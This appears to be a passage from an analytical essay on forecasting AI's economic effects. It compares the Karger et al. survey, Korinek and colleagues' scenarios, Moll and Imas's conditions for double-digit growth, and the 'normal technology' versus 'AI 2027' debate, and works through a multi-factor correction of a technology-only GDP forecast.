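A fair test would begin with every impact forecast in a fixed set of documents, including the successful ones. Coders who did not know the outcomes would note which conditions each forecaster had considered, then use the missing ones to predict whether the actual impact would be above or below the forecast. Other people would score the technology and impact predictions separately, using a rule they had set in advance. Only forecasts that were right about the technology would count, because otherwise an engineering error, such as Langer's prediction of a typewriter-sized nuclear plant, could be mistaken for neglected context.

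Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 40 of these impact forecasts were wrong and the coders had correctly predicted the direction of the error for 28. Someone tossing a coin would do that well only about once in a hundred tries. But if 28 of the 40 had been too high, always guessing "too high" would have scored just as well. The coders would have to beat that score to show that they had learned anything from the missing context.

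We can't tell from existing studies whether neglecting context made forecasts less accurate. Fye and colleagues and Mullins recorded features such as method, subject and place of publication, but not whether a forecaster had considered adoption, rules or falling costs. Mullins found no combination of the recorded features that predicted accuracy. Neglected context might explain some of the differences in accuracy, but so might luck.

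Researchers could also run an experiment in which two groups of forecasters read the same description of a new technology and predict its effect on output. One group would first have to estimate adoption, the share of the gain that users would realise, and the value of new uses. If forecasters were assigned to the groups at random and that group's forecasts proved more accurate, the attention to context would be the likely cause.

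Both designs work best on forecasts whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Coders can't judge Kahn and Wiener's list blind, because anyone who reads it today knows that businesses adopted computers and that people do not hibernate. For a forecast about 2030, coders can still record which way they expect it to miss.

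## What current AI forecasts assume, and how to correct one

Nobody can yet score the main AI forecasts of 2025 and 2026, but several forecasters stated their assumptions clearly enough to show which context they left out. One survey of economists, AI experts and others included separate questions about the technology and its effects.

### A survey that separates AI from its effects

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average.

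Respondents first put odds on three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. Respondents then forecast economic growth overall and under each scenario. Karger and colleagues told them that the scenarios described capability, not adoption, so each respondent had to judge how one would lead to the other.

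| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth 2025–29, overall | Growth 2025–29, if rapid | Growth 2045–49, overall | Growth 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists therefore expected large advances in AI and almost no change in growth, which averaged 2.4 percent a year in the five years to 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists their reasons. Some said that earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity, and others that power plants and data centres take years to build. They also mentioned ageing, falling immigration and trade wars. Those would slow growth with or without AI, so the 2.5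 percent forecast does not show how much growth the economists think AI will add.

The 3.3 percent forecast for rapid progress looks cautious partly because it covers 2025 to 2029, while the scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030, so most of those years would pass before the capabilities existed. Dates don't explain the forecast for 2045 to 2049. By then firms would have had about fifteen years to adopt the technology, but the economists' median was still only 3.5 percent, with a typical range from 1 to 7 percent. Still, an extra percentage point of annual growth would make the economy about 25 percent larger by 2050 than growth of 2.5 percent would.

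In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI can do half of the economy's tasks but has no advanced robots, so it is less capable than the AI in the survey's rapid scenario. Growth still reaches 15.4 percent a year by 2030. Although the scenario is not a prediction, that rate is about twice the upper end of what the economists expected from better technology. Most of the gap must come from assumptions about adoption, investment and bottlenecks.

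Karger and colleagues also attributed the differences between experts' long-run forecasts in their own survey mainly to disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Disagreement about how fast AI would improve mattered less, contrary to an earlier argument by the economist Tom Cunningham. The finding comes from a select group, because only about 2.5 percent of the 4,866 experts they invited are in the final sample. Weighting the economists to match the invited group on experience and continent barely changed the results, but it could not correct for differences in how interested people were in AI.

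A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, and if it does not happen, nobody will be able to score the 3.5 percent forecast. The forecast also does not isolate the effect of AI, since a world in which AI advanced that fast would probably have had more investment and fewer wars over chips.

### Three scenarios for 2030

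Korinek and colleagues feed the inputs of their three scenarios into a full model of the economy. The table gives the model's results for the start of 2030.

| Outcome in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
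| Workers' share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay in office and professional jobs, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in all other jobs, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In every scenario, GDP rises more than twice as much as total factor productivity (TFP), because firms respond to the new technology by adding capital. In the substantial scenario, TFP is 3.1 percent higher and the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital grows more than five years of saving at past rates would allow, reasoning that companies can finance computing worldwide and build it in a year or two. This assumption about context more than doubles the forecast rise in GDP.

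They admit leaving out government policy, business cycles, financial disruption and rapid progress in robotics. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public version of the model, lists further criticisms from economists who read a draft. Some thought the extreme scenario was really a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already understated what the data show. Several pointed out that the model leaves out the demand created by data-centre construction, and more than one argued that it understates how much AI could speed up technical progress.

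The demand effects that forecasts leave out work in opposite directions. Spending on AI raises output before AI makes anyone more productive. *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%* (Stan, 2026) reports that the head of the International Monetary Fund credits that spending with holding up world growth. But *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) argues that very large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes to investment, which could leave the consumer market too small to reward further AI innovation.

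This matters most in the extreme scenario, where output is 32 percent higher than without AI, but workers' total income is only 0.5 percent higher and nearly 12 percent of the workforce is unemployed. A fall in household spending would be an obvious risk, but the model cannot produce such a fall.

In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save. When they put the median answers into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario. This supports the scenario only weakly, because respondents supplied only the inputs. About 30 percent expected AI to save no time on a task that suited it, and 49 percent expected it to cut the time by at least half.

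### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Whether anyone will buy the output is one of five conditions that Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, say must all hold for growth to exceed 10 percent a year within 10 to 15 years:

- Firms automate quickly in every part of the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of moving their money to personal services or goods that need scarce materials.
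- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, and they call growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a more reasonable baseline, about twice what Karger's economists expected. They recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before naming a growth rate. Growth of only 4.7 percent a year would make people twice as rich by then, even though that sounds like a bold forecast. Making them ten times as rich would take 16.6 percent a year.

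If double-digit growth requires five conditions, its probability depends on how those conditions are related. If each had a 60 percent chance and they were independent, all five would hold 8 percent of the time (0.6^5). If a single cause, such as the arrival of cheap and reliable AI workers, determined whether all five held, the chance would be 60 percent. The conditions on automation and research are clearly related, since AI that can run a laboratory can probably also do a lot of office work.

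Models that produce fast growth give more similar results than the public debate would lead one to expect. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in its GATE model may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of useful tasks. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI also does 30 percent of tasks, and growth is 15 percent. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon firms could hand over that much work to AI. Korinek and colleagues estimate the share of work done with AI in mid-2026 at 1.4 percent.

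Moll has also bet against explosive growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its peak from a year or more earlier. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and another backer, so they would expect to profit if they think their chance of winning is above 20 percent. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count.

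The bet is a much clearer forecast than most, but it tests only part of what Moll and Imas argue. If growth reached 12 percent in 2032, their claim that rates above 10 percent are extremely unlikely would look wrong, but Moll would still win. If growth stays low, the result will not show whether AI's abilities fell short or firms were slow to use them.

### "Normal technology" and "AI 2027"

Two works from April 2025 give very different forecasts of AI's impact. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI companies build superintelligence by the end of 2027. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares the two works' assumptions.

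Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into invention, product development, adoption, and the slower changes in organisations and law. Each stage depends on lessons from the later ones, so better AI has to wait for people to use the current version. They cite a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also expect firms to keep people in charge, because poorly supervised AI makes expensive mistakes. Of the four factors, they put the share adopting and the share realised close to zero for years, and they doubt that the gain per use is as large as benchmarks suggest. They think AI could far outdo people at few real tasks, and predict that it will not meaningfully beat trained teams at forecasting elections.

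In *AI 2027*, most of the important progress happens inside a laboratory. AI systems take over programming and then research, with many of them watching experiments and stopping the weak ones early. Slow adoption by customers hardly matters, because this work does not depend on their feedback. Once AI is far more capable than people, it can do the reorganising itself, and governments and companies under pressure from rivals quickly give it more authority. Kokotajlo and colleagues thus expect an enormous gain per use, with both shares approaching one soon afterwards. They present this as a prediction and do not endorse the choices people make in the scenario.

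Evidence from 2026 supports each side on the link it emphasises. Most firms still use AI lightly, and it has had little effect on national productivity, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Their doubts about superhuman ability look weaker, because AI has solved famous mathematical problems, which didn't depend on customers adopting it. *AI 2027* has been closer on research, since METR found that AI was speeding up its own development. But the scenario depends on AI automating programming at the leading company by early 2027, and in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed less than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

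The two groups have since narrowed their disagreement. In a joint essay in late 2025, Kokotajlo's side agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They still disagree, mostly about whether laboratories can build such a system without decades of lessons from use. The economist Charles Jones, who has worked for Anthropic since the end of June 2026, considers both extremes possible but expects the next 25 to 30 years to fall somewhere between them (Jones 2026, *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of a journal article).

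Some observations would help settle the dispute. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research. If either happened while AI was still little used outside the software industry, it would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that invention has to wait for adoption. The claim would be much more plausible if agents improved quickly on short tasks but stalled on long ones until companies had tried them in real work.

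Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, adds tests from outside the laboratories, such as whether patents per research dollar start to rise and whether AI use levels off in heavily regulated industries. Health care is his main example. The share of health care businesses that use AI at all is already about average, so the test needs data on how much work they do with it.

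### Correcting a technology-only forecast

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be able to do tasks that make up 30 percent of the economy, and to cut the cost of each by 45 percent, as in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario. With workers earning 60 percent of income, the forecaster would predict that AI will raise output by 8.1 percent (0.30 × 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.081).

The forecast first needs an exact outcome and a date. Acemoglu projects 0.71 percent in total over ten years, while one of Korinek's scenarios reaches 18 percent a year, so they are about 250-fold apart. Shenk gets a 25-fold difference by comparing the ten-year total directly with the yearly rate. The forecast here is for US GDP at the start of 2035, compared with what it would have been without AI.

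The gain per use is also uncertain. MIT Stone Center compares values ranging from 2.9 percent (Acemoglu) to 24 percent (Korinek's extreme scenario).

The low value for the share of that work people do with AI is Acemoglu's 23 percent. The other two values come from extending Korinek and colleagues' adoption curves for the modest and substantial scenarios. Both curves start at 10 percent in mid-2026. Continued at the same logistic rates, the modest curve reaches 44 percent at the start of 2035 and the substantial curve reaches 90 percent.

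Firms that began using AI recently will not yet get the full gain. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that computers contributed up to five times as much over five to seven years as over one, so a new user might get a fifth of the eventual gain. On either adoption curve, about a third of the AI use in 2035 would have begun at least six years earlier. If that third yields the full gain and the rest yields a fifth, firms as a whole get 47 percent of the full gain. If the rest averages 60 percent, they get 73 percent. The high value is 100 percent, which firms might reach if AI helped them install it.

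Of the four factors, the multiplier for new uses has the weakest evidence. New uses of the telephone and the shipping container took decades to emerge, and nobody can measure in advance what new uses of AI will add by 2035. The multiplier's range of 1 to 2 and its middle value of 1.2 are guesses. Multiplying the middle values of the four factors gives 0.081 × 0.44 × 0.73 × 1.2, or a TFP gain of about 3.1 percent.

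The next step is to look for something the four factors omit in each direction. They omit investment, which could raise the forecast. If capital grows only as fast as output, GDP rises by 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times the TFP gain, and in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario the multiple is 2.7. Weak demand is also left out and could lower the forecast. If consumers cannot buy the output, as Rungcharoenkitkul fears, or lenders pull back after a crash, firms may add no capital, and GDP would then rise only as much as TFP.

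| Factor | Low | Middle | High | GDP gain in 2035 if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per use | 2.9% | 8.1% | 24% | 1.9 to 15.7% |
| Share of the work done with AI | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 2.8 to 10.9% |
| Share of the gain realised | 0.47 | 0.73 | 1 | 3.4 to 7.3% |
| Multiplier from new uses | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 4.4 to 8.8% |
| Ratio of GDP gain to TFP gain | 1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.1 to 8.4% |

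The middle values multiply to a GDP gain of 5.3 percent, about two-thirds of the original forecast. The correction is modest because extra investment and new uses offset much of the effect of slow adoption. Correcting only for adoption and reorganisation would have given 2.6 percent.

Multiplying all the low values gives 0.3 percent, and multiplying all the high ones gives 117 percent, but the factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If each has an 80 percent chance of falling between its low and high values, and the five are independent, the combined 80 percent range is about 1.2 to 23 percent. To calculate this range, the forecaster squares the logarithm of each factor's high-to-low ratio, adds the squares and takes the square root, which gives the logarithm of the combined high-to-low ratio.

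The gain per use accounts for just over half of that spread. If the forecaster knew it exactly, the range would narrow to between 2 and 14 percent. Knowing the share of work done with AI would narrow it only to between 1.5 and 19 percent. This need not contradict Karger and colleagues' finding that experts disagree more about economic effects than about AI progress. The gain per use here covers the cost saving on each task as well as what AI can do, and the saving depends partly on how people work with AI.

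The middle estimate, spread over eight and a half years, adds about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth. If growth would otherwise be 2 percent, the total is 2.6 percent, close to what the surveyed economists expect. The top of the range adds about 2.4 points, near the lower end of Moll and Imas's baseline.

Forecasts for AI can be checked against past technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that yearly TFP growth rose by 0.6 points during the computer boom of the late 1990s. The middle estimate for AI is somewhat smaller, at about 0.4 points a year, which is plausible for a technology that firms are still learning to use. The comparison partly depends on what kind of technology AI is. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one, with inventions that affect growth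 for longer because they lead to further innovation.

Good reasons to expect faster growth have misled people before. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) describes how rising education, cheaper computing and better travel could have persuaded an economist in the late 1960s that growth was about to double. American growth slumped after 1970 instead. We can't estimate the odds for AI from one such episode, but comparing AI only with technologies known to have raised growth makes high estimates look more likely than they are.

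Finally, the forecaster can name observations that would change the estimate before 2035. By mid-2028, people would be doing about 15 percent of the suitable work with AI on one adoption curve and about 24 percent on the other. The forecaster could tell which curve adoption is following from a survey of how employees spend their time, but not from the share of firms that have tried AI. For investment, *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses technology companies' capital spending as an early sign. That spending reflects what the companies expect from AI, so it should change the estimate less than evidence that their customers are getting more done.

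### When the factors depend on each other

The range of 1.2 to 23 percent is too narrow because it was calculated as if the factors were independent. Firms adopt technology faster when it is more capable and reliable. If the gain per use and the share of work done with AI always rose and fell together, the range would widen to between 0.8 and 35 percent, with the same middle estimate. High adoption would also produce more new uses and attract more investment, which would widen the range further.

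Some connections work the other way. Firms usually start where a technology saves the most, as farmers did with hybrid corn, so the average saving may fall as AI spreads to less suitable work. A forecast that applies the savings from early trials to near-universal adoption would then be too high. Nobody has measured how strong these connections are for AI, so forecasters should try several assumptions and report how much the range changes.

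An estimate made by multiplying smooth ranges also handles sudden change badly. If AI research began to accelerate itself, as Kokotajlo expects, the gain per use could rise far above the table's 24 percent within a few years. Stretching every range to cover that case would make the ordinary estimate too wide to be useful. It is better to forecast the runaway case separately and state its probability, even though Erdil and Kokotajlo give it very different odds.

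Splitting the chain into more factors can also make a forecast worse. A forecaster might multiply the estimate by 0.8 for managers' approval, again for employees' acceptance and again for insurers' consent. Together these cut the estimate by almost half (0.8³ = 0.51), although the adoption figure already reflected all three obstacles. Each new factor is another chance to count the same delay twice, and because obstacles are easier to list than uses nobody has thought of yet, the errors will tend to push the forecast down.
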